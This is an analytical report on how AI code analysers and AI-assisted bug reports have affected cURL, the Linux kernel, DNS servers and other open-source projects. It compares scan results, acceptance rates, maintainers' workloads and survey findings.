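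The report of October's HIGH-severity vulnerability was worth the effort. Luna Tong of Anthropic sent it in with a ready-made test environment in which the maintainers could watch the attack work. Stenberg called both the report and the test environment "awesome" and urged his readers to try the environment themselves.

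## What known AI tools found when they scanned cURL

Unusually, the maintainers knew which tool Luna Tong had used. Few reporters name theirs, but since August 2025 several companies and researchers have run AI code analysers on cURL and named them. These tools use a language model to look for faults in source code. For many of the scans, Stenberg has published how many findings his team received and how many it accepted.

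Three scans from 2026 have complete counts: one with Anthropic's Mythos model in May, one by AISLE in August, and one by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service in November. Together they produced 79 findings. The maintainers accepted 12 as vulnerabilities (15 per cent), classed 59 as plain bugs (75 per cent) and rejected 8 (10 per cent).

Ordinary reports had almost the same share of vulnerabilities as these scans, but about 42 per cent of them identified no fault. Findings from the scans were therefore much more likely to be correct, though no more likely to matter for security. Companies that put their name to a scan probably check the results before sending them, whereas anyone with an AI subscription can send cURL an ordinary report.

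| Date | Tool | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google's Big Sleep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September to October 2025 | ZeroPath and AISLE | 809 | No separate figure | About 120 fixes, including any vulnerabilities | Few obvious ones |
| March 2026 | Unnamed tool, run by Stenberg | Almost 100 | No separate figure | Perhaps 80 to 90% accurate | Perhaps 10 to 20% |
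| May 2026 | Mythos | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 | 1, plus about 20 listed separately | 3 |
| June 2026 | Probably OpenAI's models, used by a Trail of Bits engineer | 22 | 1 | Most of the rest, including unclear documentation | "A few" |
| 24 August 2026 | Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security | 0 new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late August 2026 | AISLE | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| September to October 2026 | AISLE | No total | 18 | No separate figure | No figure |
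| November 2026 | OSS-Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| December 2026 | OSS-Scanner | 25 | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed |

The plain bugs and the single error in AISLE's late-August row are the company's own count. The other complete rows come from Stenberg.

### How AI analysers differ from older tools

cURL's developers relied on automatic checks long before language models could read code. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg describes these checks as rungs on a ladder. First, compilers, which translate source code into a working program, got better at warning about suspicious lines. Then came static analysers, which trace the possible paths through a program without running it and look for mistakes such as memory that it never releases. In the mid-2010s the project added fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random or damaged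 inputs until something breaks.

The team runs several of these tools all the time and fixes everything they flag. So Stenberg was surprised in September 2025 when an AI analyser called ZeroPath reported more than 200 new potential problems.

He thinks one of the main reasons is that AI analysers don't need a build, which is a version of the program assembled for a particular system with a particular set of options. A conventional analyser checks only the code in the build. For example, cURL can encrypt its traffic with any of several outside libraries, and a build that uses OpenSSL leaves out the code written for wolfSSL. Developers can combine cURL's options and libraries in too many ways for anyone to build and check them all, but a language model reads the source files as text, including code for systems that nobody on the team owns.

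AISLE's results fit this explanation. Two of its first five CVEs were in the code for wolfSSH, an optional library for secure file transfers. Three of the six it received in September 2026 concerned code for one encryption library.

AI analysers also read code comments, which compilers ignore. In 2025, one found a mismatch between the comment and the code for `Curl_resolv`, a function that looks up a host's address. According to the comment, the function would pass back its result through a certain argument "if one is provided". The code wrote to that argument every time, so any caller that left it out would crash the program.

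The argument had never been optional, so the maintainers corrected the comment. Conventional tools were unlikely to detect the error, because the code did what its author intended. Stenberg points out that the same method can also produce false findings when a comment is out of date and the code is right.

Language models have also been trained on a lot of text about internet protocols and other people's libraries. A conventional analyser can check that cURL handles memory properly but usually can't tell whether it follows the rules of the protocol it implements. The 2025 findings included code that broke the rules of telnet, an old protocol for logging in to remote computers. Other findings concerned the boundary between cURL and the libraries it calls, where the code on each side may rely on wrong assumptions about the other.

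In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that he had not yet seen an AI report a new type of vulnerability, only new instances of known types. Even so, he now values the AI tools above the older ones. Coverity's scanning service stopped working in the spring of 2026. cURL had used the static analyser for well over a decade, but Stenberg doubted that the team would miss it much. By then the project was using Codex Security, ZeroPath, Augment Code and GitHub Copilot, whose code reviews he had called "mostly underwhelming" only eight months earlier.

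### The first lists

On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep project, which uses an AI agent to search software for unknown vulnerabilities, reported the flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. Stenberg could not tell how the work was divided between the agent and the people working with it, and he said the whole exchange had felt very human.

In mid-September Joshua Rogers, then new to the project, reported a flaw in cURL's support for krb5-ftp, a little-used way of securing file transfers. The report was correct, but the flaw didn't get a CVE because another fault in the feature kept anyone from reaching the dangerous part. The team removed the feature. Rogers then offered the maintainers a list of over 200 other potential issues. Stenberg understood that Rogers had found most of them with ZeroPath.

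Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through that list in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. They thought they had finished, but Rogers then sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 items. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, whose first report had arrived while they were working, sent about 20. The team kept the lists private in case they contained vulnerabilities.

By the time of Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, the total number of findings had reached 809. About 15 per cent of them, or roughly 120, had led to fixes. If the first 200 or so findings accounted for 50 of these fixes, the remaining 600 led to about 70, so the share worth fixing fell from a quarter to about 12 per cent.

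Stenberg wrote that few of the findings were obvious false positives, although the team fixed only 15 per cent of them. It dismissed many of the others because they were too minor or because it disagreed with them. The typical faults were mixed-up variables, misread return codes and small memory leaks, one of which had been in plain sight for more than a decade. Stenberg called the tools "more evolution than revolution", noting that cURL normally fixes several hundred bugs per release.

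Vendors report higher figures. Walker (2026), writing for ZeroPath in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, credits Rogers's work with nearly 170 fixes, more than Stenberg's October figure for Rogers and AISLE combined. Later work may explain the difference, since ZeroPath gave the project access to its tool and further scans followed. Walker also mentions that Rogers used other AI scanners, so not all the credit belongs to one product.

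AISLE contributed less, but it found more confirmed vulnerabilities than Stenberg's early lists suggest. The company's *AISLE Discovered 5 CVEs in curl* (2026) reports 24 code changes and five CVEs from the months before cURL ended its bounty. The project started using AISLE's analyser in February 2026.

A month later Stenberg ran one of the project's AI tools, which he didn't name, at its maximum setting. It returned almost 100 issues, and in his weekly email of 20 March 2026 he guessed that 80 to 90 per cent were accurate. He wrote that none were terrible, but several were "oopsies and gotchas" that the team was happy to fix.

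By May, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's code analyser, Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in cURL. Stenberg estimated that a dozen or more of the faults had become CVEs. He gave one figure for all three tools, so Codex Security's share is unknown.

### Mythos and the "marketing" verdict

Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release in April but offered some open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract, but weeks passed without the promised access. Someone who already had access then scanned cURL for him, and the team received the results on 6 May.

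*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes the scan's description of its method. Several instances of the model read different files in parallel and suggested possible faults. The main session then checked each one against the source code before recording it. The scan also used cURL's public list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

The results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing because only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, his team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated its severity LOW. Three others described behaviour that cURL's documentation already warned about, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The results also listed about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were well explained, with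 barely any false positives.

Stenberg had expected a long list of findings. He concluded that the hype around Mythos had so far been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the tools he had already tried. But he was judging only its results on cURL, and said the model might do much better elsewhere. In the same post he called AI analysers in general significantly better than any traditional tool, and warned that projects that did not use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

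Many people replied that cURL was a poor test because it is among the most heavily checked programs. The Mythos results had opened with a similar prediction that the most heavily used parts of the code were unlikely to contain any problems. Stenberg also wrote that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he later answered that this checking was the result of decades of work, and that cURL still had bugs and security problems.

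*On curl and Mythos* (2026), a post on the personal blog anderegg.ca, added that the cURL team had not been able to run the model themselves. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so another attempt might have found more. Stenberg had not much minded not having direct access, since he wouldn't have had time to try many prompts anyway. Much like Stenberg, the blogger guessed that Mythos was probably only a little better than other current models.

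Walker concluded instead that the model matters less than the harness, the software that controls which code the model reads, what it looks for and how it checks the results. He may well be right, but his evidence doesn't show it. He compared the single vulnerability from the Mythos scan with nearly 170 fixes from Rogers's work, most of which were for bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. The comparable number for Mythos is about twenty, from code that ZeroPath and others had already searched.

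The next cURL release came out on 24 June with 18 new CVEs, one of which Mythos had found. Nearly all 18 flaws must have been in the code that Mythos scanned, because the previous release dated from 29 April, a week before the Mythos results arrived.

The earlier scans therefore can't fully explain Mythos's short list, because there was plenty left to find. The objection about access is stronger. The other 17 came from many people using different tools over several weeks, while Mythos got one scan with settings someone else chose. Stenberg's verdict was a fair judgement of that scan, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could have found if someone had kept working with it.

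The scan reported no vulnerabilities involving memory errors, which are often the most dangerous kind in a program written in C. That result looked doubtful two weeks later, when Rogers, who had since joined AISLE, reported his HTTP/2 use-after-free, a memory error that had been in cURL for more than three years.

In *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl*, AISLE (2026) claims to have found six of the flaws in the June release, including that one. Another of the six dated from March 2001, making it the oldest vulnerability anyone had reported in cURL. If an application changed the certificate it used to prove its identity, libcurl could keep using a connection opened with the old one. The team rated this flaw LOW.

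AISLE also says that the next most successful AI security company found three of the 18, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. That leaves seven unaccounted for, some of which may have come from the same models. AISLE's system can run on models from various companies, so its lead doesn't show that any particular model is better or worse.

OpenAI's models probably scanned cURL again in early June, when an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. The week's work turned up 22 issues and one confirmed vulnerability, about as much as the Mythos scan.

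### Empty lists, then 29 reports

In his August emails, Stenberg described a low rate of reports and a week with no new confirmed vulnerabilities. On 24 August he posted on Mastodon that Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security were finding nothing more.

AISLE then ran its system on the code. The next day Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. The maintainers accepted six of the 29 as vulnerabilities, all rated LOW, in time for the 2 September release. In a customer story about the project, AISLE says the team found only one of the 29 wrong and classed the others as minor bugs.

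Fort presents this as a six-to-zero win over the two big AI companies. The result deserves to be taken seriously because Stenberg had announced the empty lists before AISLE started, and his team, not AISLE, decided which findings were vulnerabilities. But the comparison is a little less even than Fort suggests, because it was between an updated tool and tools whose earlier findings the team had already dealt with. Stenberg had written that Mythos could not find "any more", so the zero did not include what it had found before. cURL had also been using AISLE's analyser for half a year, but AISLE had improved it over the summer.

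Code can still contain bugs when one analyser, or even three, has found none.

According to AISLE, Stenberg then asked the company for a full audit, which produced 18 of the 24 CVEs published on 14 October. With the six in June and the six in September, that makes 30 of the 51 vulnerabilities cURL published in those three releases, or 59 per cent. AISLE benefits from a high count, but it can't easily inflate this one because the advisories credit the finder of each flaw. Stenberg also confirmed in his weekly email of 5 September 2026 that most of the reports then waiting had come from AISLE.

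The reports created a lot of work for the maintainers. In his email of 13 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had finally cleared the inbox and written advisories for thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities. Then more reports arrived, leaving half a dozen new ones to assess.

One company with one improved system, rather than many unconnected people with AI subscriptions, could therefore account for much of the autumn surge. A maintainer can ask a single company to slow down or to send its findings in a convenient form, which is hard to arrange with hundreds of separate reporters.

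### The HIGH vulnerability

Two days after that email, Tong reported October's HIGH vulnerability, CVE-2026-92392. She had used Anthropic's new OSS-Scanner more than a month before cURL signed up for the service.

The flaw was another use-after-free, which could occur after certain failed uploads over HTTP/2. Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), explains that HTTP/2 makes such mistakes easier to make because it carries several transfers over one connection, and each can end at a different time. For some years the team has been replacing the internal pointers involved in such bugs with identifiers that libcurl looks up when it needs them. Looking them up is slightly slower, but it leads to less damage when the program loses track of a transfer.

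Tong's discovery is the best evidence from cURL against Stenberg's verdict in May. Anthropic had said that its AI could find dangerous flaws in important software, and one of its employees then used its scanner to find the worst flaw in cURL for years. The code had already been through all the scans described above, and AISLE had scanned all of it only three weeks earlier without reporting anything that the team considered HIGH severity.

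Rankings by CVE count reveal little about how important each finding was. AISLE found 18 of the vulnerabilities in the October release and Tong found one, but the team brought the release forward because of hers.

Still, this is a single flaw, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the AI contributed. Stenberg wrote only that the scanner "presumably" involves Anthropic's models. He did not say how much Tong contributed to finding the flaw or to working out that an attacker could do more with it than cause a crash. Mythos had found nothing on 24 August. The different result within the following three weeks could be due to a change in the model or the harness, the luck of another run, or the attention of a skilled person.

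### Forty-five findings in one email

cURL joined OSS-Scanner at the end of October, after Max Dymond, one of its maintainers, applied. Anthropic runs the scans on its own computers and emails the results. Stenberg did not think it had said which model it uses or how often it repeats a scan.

The first email, on the morning of 5 November, reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 LOW. Each came with a reproducer and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg entered the vulnerabilities in the public tracker over several days to make them easier on his colleagues. Two weeks later, nobody had yet looked at another 23 findings, which Anthropic described as ordinary bugs.

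The maintainers accepted five of the findings as vulnerabilities, including the one rated MEDIUM, which they lowered to LOW. Three of the four incorrect findings were simply not bugs, but the fourth identified cURL's correct code as the flaw, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who accepted that patch because 41 of the scanner's 45 findings were real could have made cURL less safe.

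Stenberg judged the findings high quality but "way too eager" in calling things vulnerabilities. The team accepted 11 per cent, about half the share it had accepted from AISLE in August (six out of 29). OSS-Scanner is not necessarily the worse tool, because the maintainers had raised their standard for LOW in the meantime and AISLE had already found many of the flaws present in the summer.

Stenberg did not regret signing up. He reasoned that if the team hadn't asked Anthropic for the scan, other people with capable tools would probably have found the same faults and reported them one at a time. But he called the findings trivial and wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if they stayed that way. He wrote that all the findings in the December batch were rated LOW.

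## What maintainers of other projects report

In the spring of 2026, maintainers of about 30 other open-source projects said they were also getting a flood of AI-assisted security reports, but not all of them found the reports as accurate as Stenberg did. By March, most of the reports sent to the Linux kernel's security mailing list were correct. But the maintainers of BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses, dismissed 89 per cent of the reports from one bounty programme.

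### The LinkedIn thread and the Mastodon poll

Maintainers of glibc (the standard C library on most Linux systems), the text editor Vim, and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside the browser) backed Stenberg on LinkedIn. Elektroniktidningen did not name them or print any figures from them. It did name Willy Tarreau of HAProxy, who had seen the same flaw reported several days in a row.

Before he wrote *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg ran what he called a "quick unscientific poll" on Mastodon, asking whether other projects saw the same trends. He lists 28 projects in the post, including cURL. The others range from Firefox, Git and Python to the photo storage app Immich and the to-do list app Vikunja. Stenberg showed the same list in his October slides with the caption "Everyone".

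Stenberg's list includes only projects whose maintainers happened to see his question and answered it, so it isn't the random selection he described. Maintainers with nothing unusual to report had less reason to reply, so the poll can't be used to estimate what share of projects have the problem. Stenberg gave no counts for any of the projects and wrote only that the numbers and volumes vary.

The list also leans towards C and C++ programs, where a small mistake can corrupt memory. They make up about 20 of the 28 projects, and many of them handle network traffic or encryption, which most open-source projects don't. Still, the trend isn't confined to C and C++, since Django and urllib3 are Python projects, Prometheus uses Go and Sequoia PGP uses Rust.

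The replies are more useful for ruling out explanations that apply only to cURL. The Linux kernel's security team and BIND both saw a surge without making the changes that might seem to explain cURL's improvement. After ending its bounty, cURL tried taking reports on GitHub, then went back to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg noticed better reports from then on. The kernel team takes reports by email, and BIND uses its own issue tracker and a different bounty platform.

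HackerOne's earlier comparison had shown no rise at Ruby or Node.js, but by April 2026 Ruby was on Stenberg's list and a Node.js maintainer had backed him on LinkedIn. The surge probably reached those projects later.

### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a far bigger project than cURL. In his 2026 slides *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 5,221 developers for the previous year. He maintains the stable kernel releases and has been on the security team since it began in 2005.

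Kernel maintainers also went through a period of bad AI reports. In an undated post, Kroah-Hartman complained of several a week that turned out to be "totally false" because the tool couldn't make sense of C code. He later told the technology site The Register that the reports were now real, though he couldn't explain the change. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) published the interview on 26 March as *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*.

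Tarreau, who also works on kernel security, quantified the rise in a comment on LWN that month, which Willison (2026) reposted. About two years earlier, the kernel security list had received two or three reports a week. Over the past year this had reached "probably 10 a week", an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

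Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, which is between four and eight times what cURL was getting in mid-April and at least three and a half times the kernel's rate the year before. Tarreau was estimating from memory, so the multiples are rough, but the increase is large enough to be clear without exact counts.

Tarreau saw the volume of reports jump from January, Kroah-Hartman noticed better reports in late February, and Stenberg noticed them in March. This close timing also supports Stenberg's view that the tools had improved.

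Tarreau wrote that the team now saw two people report the same bug every day, possibly using slightly different tools, which had never happened before. In an April discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source vulnerabilities, Tarreau (2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*) argued that someone determined enough could find the same problem by running a small model several times, and that bigger models "just find faster".

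On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained publicly about duplicate reports. In *Linux 7.1-rc4*, the message announcing a test version of the kernel, Torvalds (2026) wrote that a "continued flood of AI reports" had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as quoted in the LWN item *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right developers or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

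The list is private, so reporters can't see whether someone else has already reported the same bug. Torvalds concluded that treating AI-found bugs as secret was pointless. Tarreau had been saying the same about embargoes for months. Torvalds also asked reporters to write a patch and "add some real value on *top* of what the AI did", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026).

Tarreau's figure of five to ten reports a day includes duplicates, but he didn't estimate how many. If three people report the same bug, all three reports may be correct, but the kernel gains only one fix.

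On 3 May Tarreau proposed changes to the kernel's instructions for bug reporters. He wrote that most of the bugs that reached the security team were "just regular bugs" that people had wrongly described as security bugs. In his draft, he attributed this to "ignorance or misunderstanding" of the kernel's threat model, which states whom the software is supposed to protect and against what. When Slashdot quoted the new documentation two weeks later, the wording had softened to "a lack of awareness".

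The proposed threat model excludes many kinds of bug from counting as security bugs. If a corrupted disk image crashes the kernel, for example, it is generally an ordinary bug, because the kernel assumes that whoever runs the machine controls its disks. The same goes for anything the root user does, since root already has full power over the system. Bugs that need a fake USB device to trigger them don't count either.

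Tarreau says that most reports are correct and that most concern ordinary bugs. The pattern is similar at cURL, where 58 per cent of reports were accurate and 15 per cent described vulnerabilities.

The kernel still gets bad reports, though. According to its documentation, which the site North Echo quotes, maintainers are "sometimes forced to ignore such reports due to their poor quality or accuracy". Kroah-Hartman wrote in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, his slides for a 2026 conference in Korea, that the "best" models were still wrong a quarter of the time. The preceding slide is about asking a model to fix code, so he may have meant its patches as much as its bug reports.

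Kroah-Hartman and Torvalds seem to disagree about whether the kernel can cope. "For the kernel, we can handle it," Kroah-Hartman said in the Register interview, adding that smaller projects needed help. Less than two months later, Torvalds called the security list unmanageable. That same month, Kroah-Hartman said in another Register article, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, that the recent flaws were "very minor" and that he saw no "real uptick in our actual bug fixes".

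His slides suggest how both men could be right. The kernel accepted 78,209 changes in 2025, or about 214 a day. Even if ten security reports a day all led to separate fixes, those fixes would add less than 5 per cent. Thousands of developers can absorb such an increase without noticing, but the few people who read the private list have to deal with every report first. cURL has no such reserve of developers, and the people who triage its reports also write many of the fixes.

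Of these maintainers, Kroah-Hartman came closest to denying a rise, but his remark was about fixes, not reports. It may also be out of date. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs per kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000 by September.

The reports are also spread unevenly across the kernel. In the abstract for a July keynote at a networking conference, Kroah-Hartman told the audience that their part of the code was "taking the brunt" of the reports. He put "security" in quotation marks when describing them.

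Some of the kernel's networking code is decades old and unmaintained. In April developers proposed deleting several pieces of it to avoid handling reports about them, according to another LWN item, *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports*. The candidates included drivers for old network cards, ISDN telephone lines and amateur radio. The developer who wanted to drop the radio code said it had long been prone to bugs and nobody had volunteered to help. cURL's developers had made the same choice when they removed krb5-ftp.

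### OpenStack and wolfSSL

Other maintainers describe the strain but haven't published numbers. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a large collection of mostly Python software for running cloud services. He began the April discussion on oss-security. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his projects were under a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models.

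In a follow-up the next day, Stanley wrote that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports in private had led to more accidental leaks of details before a fix was ready. To keep up, developers had also begun pasting secret reports into public AI services, and many resisted being told to stop.

Stanley didn't estimate how many of the reports were accurate. But he worried that other people would find the same flaws with the same tools, which suggests he thought many of the flaws were real.

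Stenberg also lists the encryption library wolfSSL. In his weekly email of 26 June 2026, he wrote that it had been "struggling with this vulnerability avalanche" and had just released a version with many security fixes. When the cURL team tried that version, one of cURL's tests failed because a wolfSSL function now returned an unexpected value. Stenberg reported the problem to wolfSSL. Hurried fixes in one project can thus create work in the projects that depend on it.

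This is second-hand testimony from someone whose own account it supports, so it is weaker evidence than Stanley's and Tarreau's descriptions of their own work.

### DNS servers

On 20 May Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told the oss-security list which other maintainers were "under similar floods". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) pointed to the Linux kernel and to BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three servers for DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The DNS servers' maintainers have published more figures than almost anyone else, and their figures are much less favourable to the people sending the reports.

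The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND, opened a bounty programme on the platform YesWeHack in December 2025, with funding from a European Commission project. By mid-April the programme had brought in 150 reports, about as many as BIND would normally get in ten years. ISC's *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (2026) lists 8 as valid, 8 as still under investigation and 134 as dismissed. By then ISC had paused the programme to catch up.

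ISC had accepted 5.6 per cent of the reports it had decided on. Even if all eight open reports proved valid, the rate would be 10.7 per cent, compared with cURL's 15 to 16 per cent in the same month.

According to ISC, the most common failing was a false statement about what the code does. One reporter claimed a HIGH-severity flaw in two macros (named shortcuts for longer pieces of code) that nothing in BIND uses. Others reported vulnerabilities in test programs that no user runs. One report amounted to a complaint that the server in charge of a domain can change that domain's records, which it is meant to do.

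The 89 per cent is not directly comparable with cURL's 42 per cent of reports that identify no fault, because some of ISC's examples of false positives are real defects. For example, BIND can freeze while loading its settings if an administrator has nested certain access rules inside one another. ISC accepts that this happens but doesn't consider it a vulnerability, because only the administrator can cause it. The cURL team would probably record this as a plain bug and count the report as accurate. ISC hasn't published how many of the 134 were of this kind.

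A month later, maintainers of several DNS servers gave a joint talk with newer figures. The table's numbers come from *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026). The PowerDNS totals include its companion program, dnsdist.

| Program | CVEs in all of 2025 | CVEs in 2026, to about 20 May | Confirmation rate | Waiting for triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIND | 8 | 11 | Under 10% | 20 outside reports and 500 internal findings |
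| Unbound | 3 | 11 | No figure | 40 outside reports |
| PowerDNS | 8 | 30 | About 5% | About 100 |

PowerDNS rejected about 19 out of 20 claimed vulnerabilities but still published 30 CVEs in under five months, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. If all 30 came from outside reports, a 5 per cent acceptance rate implies around 600 reports, or more than four a day. The number of real vulnerabilities reported to a project can rise even when most reports are wrong, if the total number of reports grows fast enough.

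Stenberg's list of projects that see "this trend", from his Mastodon poll, includes BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS. He published it only six days after ISC had complained of a high rate of false positives, so whoever answered for BIND is very unlikely to have meant that most reports were accurate. They may have been agreeing that there were far more reports and that AI was behind them. Stenberg didn't ask about volume and quality separately, so a project's presence on the list is good evidence of higher volume but weak evidence of higher quality.

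The DNS projects may have fared worse than cURL because the YesWeHack programme paid for valid reports, while cURL had stopped paying. Stenberg suspected that money had drawn poor reports to cURL, though ISC thought its own reporters were well motivated and worked under fairly strict rules. Another possible reason is that some of the 150 reports must date from before late February, when Kroah-Hartman noticed the improvement.

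Part of the answer may be that a model that reads only the source code can mistake trust built into DNS for a security hole. For example, the organisation that runs .org can redirect example.org wherever it likes, because DNS gives it authority over every name under .org. Špaček and colleagues asked reporters to describe their threat model and check that it matches DNS, adding that a malicious parent zone, such as a hostile .org, "does not count!"

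Their other explanation was ambition. One of their slides expanded CVE as "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer", and they complained of people who value the number of CVEs above their quality. In June, Morishita (2026) repeated the figures to a Japanese audience and quoted a developer's plea to a bug reporter: "your reports are causing strain on real people in a very small team".

ISC blamed outside reports for delays to its maintainers' own security findings, which are more likely to be valid. In April, the maintainers' findings had been open for 25 months on average, compared with seven for outside researchers' findings. AI can't be the main cause of that gap, because an average of 25 months means many of the issues were already old when the surge began.

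By May, the 500 internal findings in BIND's queue (see the table) outnumbered the waiting outside reports by 25 to one. Most of them presumably came from ISC's own AI analysis of the code. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) puts the rate of triage at more than ten times the historic level, but that includes findings from this analysis. ISC postponed BIND's next stable branch until at least the end of 2026 to make time for the work.

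## Studies and surveys across many projects

Maintainers disagreed about how accurate the new reports were, but a study and a survey from autumn 2026 give a broader picture across many projects. In a sample of 101 popular projects, maintainers confirmed 61 per cent of the AI-involved bug reports they reached a verdict on, and that share was rising. Respondents to a Linux Foundation survey, however, estimated that a quarter of the code changes they received were AI slop. Neither covered private security reports, so both provide only indirect evidence about Stenberg's claims.

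### How "Copilot or Culprit?" sampled and judged reports

In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. They started with the 100 most-starred GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages. They kept the software projects that had received between 500 and 4,000 issues (entries in the public tracker) over the period, including at least one in 2026. From the remaining 376, they picked 100 at random, then added the Linux kernel.

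Random selection makes this better evidence than Stenberg's Mastodon poll. But the sample contains only very popular projects, with a median of 50,500 stars, so it doesn't show how a little-known library with one maintainer is coping. The limit of 4,000 issues also excludes the busiest trackers, and reports may have grown fastest in some of those.

The projects had 171,819 entries, too many for people to read. A language model, GLM 5.3, picked out the bug reports and then recorded whether AI was involved and what the maintainers had decided. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, repeated the work, and three human reviewers settled the cases where the two disagreed. The reviewers also checked 500 of the entries labelled as bug reports and agreed with every label. A mistake that both models made about AI involvement or the maintainers' decisions could have gone unnoticed.

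Liu and colleagues counted a report as AI-involved if the discussion showed that the reporter had used AI, or if a maintainer suspected it. They called a report AI-discovered if an AI was the first to identify the possible bug, and AI-assisted if a person ran into a problem and then used AI to investigate it or write it up. They labelled all remaining reports "Other", including any whose reporters had used AI without saying so.

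The study classified reports by the maintainers' replies. A report was valid if they confirmed the bug, invalid if they rejected it and uncertain if they did neither. "Valid" means roughly what "accurate" means for cURL's reports, though the study can class a duplicate as invalid even when the bug is real.

### AI's share of public bug reports

AI played a part in 0.7 per cent of the bug reports from 2024 and 1.9 per cent of those from 2025. The share reached 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and 11.1 per cent in September alone.

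| | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-involved reports | 292 | 769 | 1,939 |
| AI-discovered reports among them | 1 | 23 | 372 |
| Accounts that sent AI-involved reports | 259 | 708 | 1,385 |
| Projects that received any | 55 | 87 | 99 |

The total number of bug reports in these public trackers stayed fairly stable, whereas reports to cURL doubled. Most reporters who used AI would probably have reported their bugs anyway. About 70 per cent of AI-assisted reports came from people who had hit a problem while using the software, close to the 66 per cent for reports with no known AI involvement.

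AI-discovered reports look more like the ones cURL receives. Just over half came from reading source code and only 14 per cent from ordinary use. AI-discovered reports are still rare in public trackers, making up about 2.6 per cent of all bug reports in September 2026 and nearly 24 per cent of those that involved AI.

### Why 8.3 per cent doesn't contradict Stenberg

Stenberg's figure for cURL's recent vulnerability reports was, in effect, 100 per cent. It is so much higher mainly because he was describing a different kind of report. Most people who write in a public tracker have a program that doesn't work, which they can notice without AI. People who report a vulnerability have usually searched the code for it, and AI tools are now good at that. Projects generally ask for such reports in private, so a study of public trackers misses most of them.

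Liu and colleagues also miss undisclosed AI use, whereas Stenberg judges by the style of the report. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that contributors had disclosed using AI in only 14 per cent of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that maintainers had flagged as slop. If bug reporters disclosed AI use at the same rate, a measured share of 8.3 per cent would mean a true share of 59 per cent.

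Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that about one contributor in five in the Linux Foundation survey never mentions AI use. If everyone else always mentioned it, the true share would be only a little over 10 per cent. But people whose work gets flagged as slop are probably less open than most, so 8.3 per cent is best read as a minimum. Even 59 per cent is far from every report, so undeclared use can't explain the whole gap.

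Style is also a less reliable sign of AI involvement in public trackers than Stenberg finds it in his inbox. The median AI-involved report in the study had 2,573 characters, 57 per cent more than the median of 1,636 for other reports. Stenberg, by contrast, described reports eight times as long as a human would need.

### Completeness and validity

Liu and colleagues checked each report for seven things a maintainer needs, such as the affected component, the steps that reproduce the problem and the software version. They rated 51 per cent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 34 per cent of the others. Part of the gap arises because AI-involved reports are concentrated in certain projects and recent months. When the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter, the gap shrank to 8.7 percentage points.

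The maintainers' verdicts show less of an advantage.

| Type of report | Confirmed | Rejected | No verdict | Confirmed, as a share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| All AI-involved, including suspected | 31.2% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| Other | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

AI-involved reports seem to do ten points better than the others in the last column, but the difference disappears in comparisons within the same project and quarter. Over the whole period, a report written with AI was about as likely to be right as one from the same project without known AI use.

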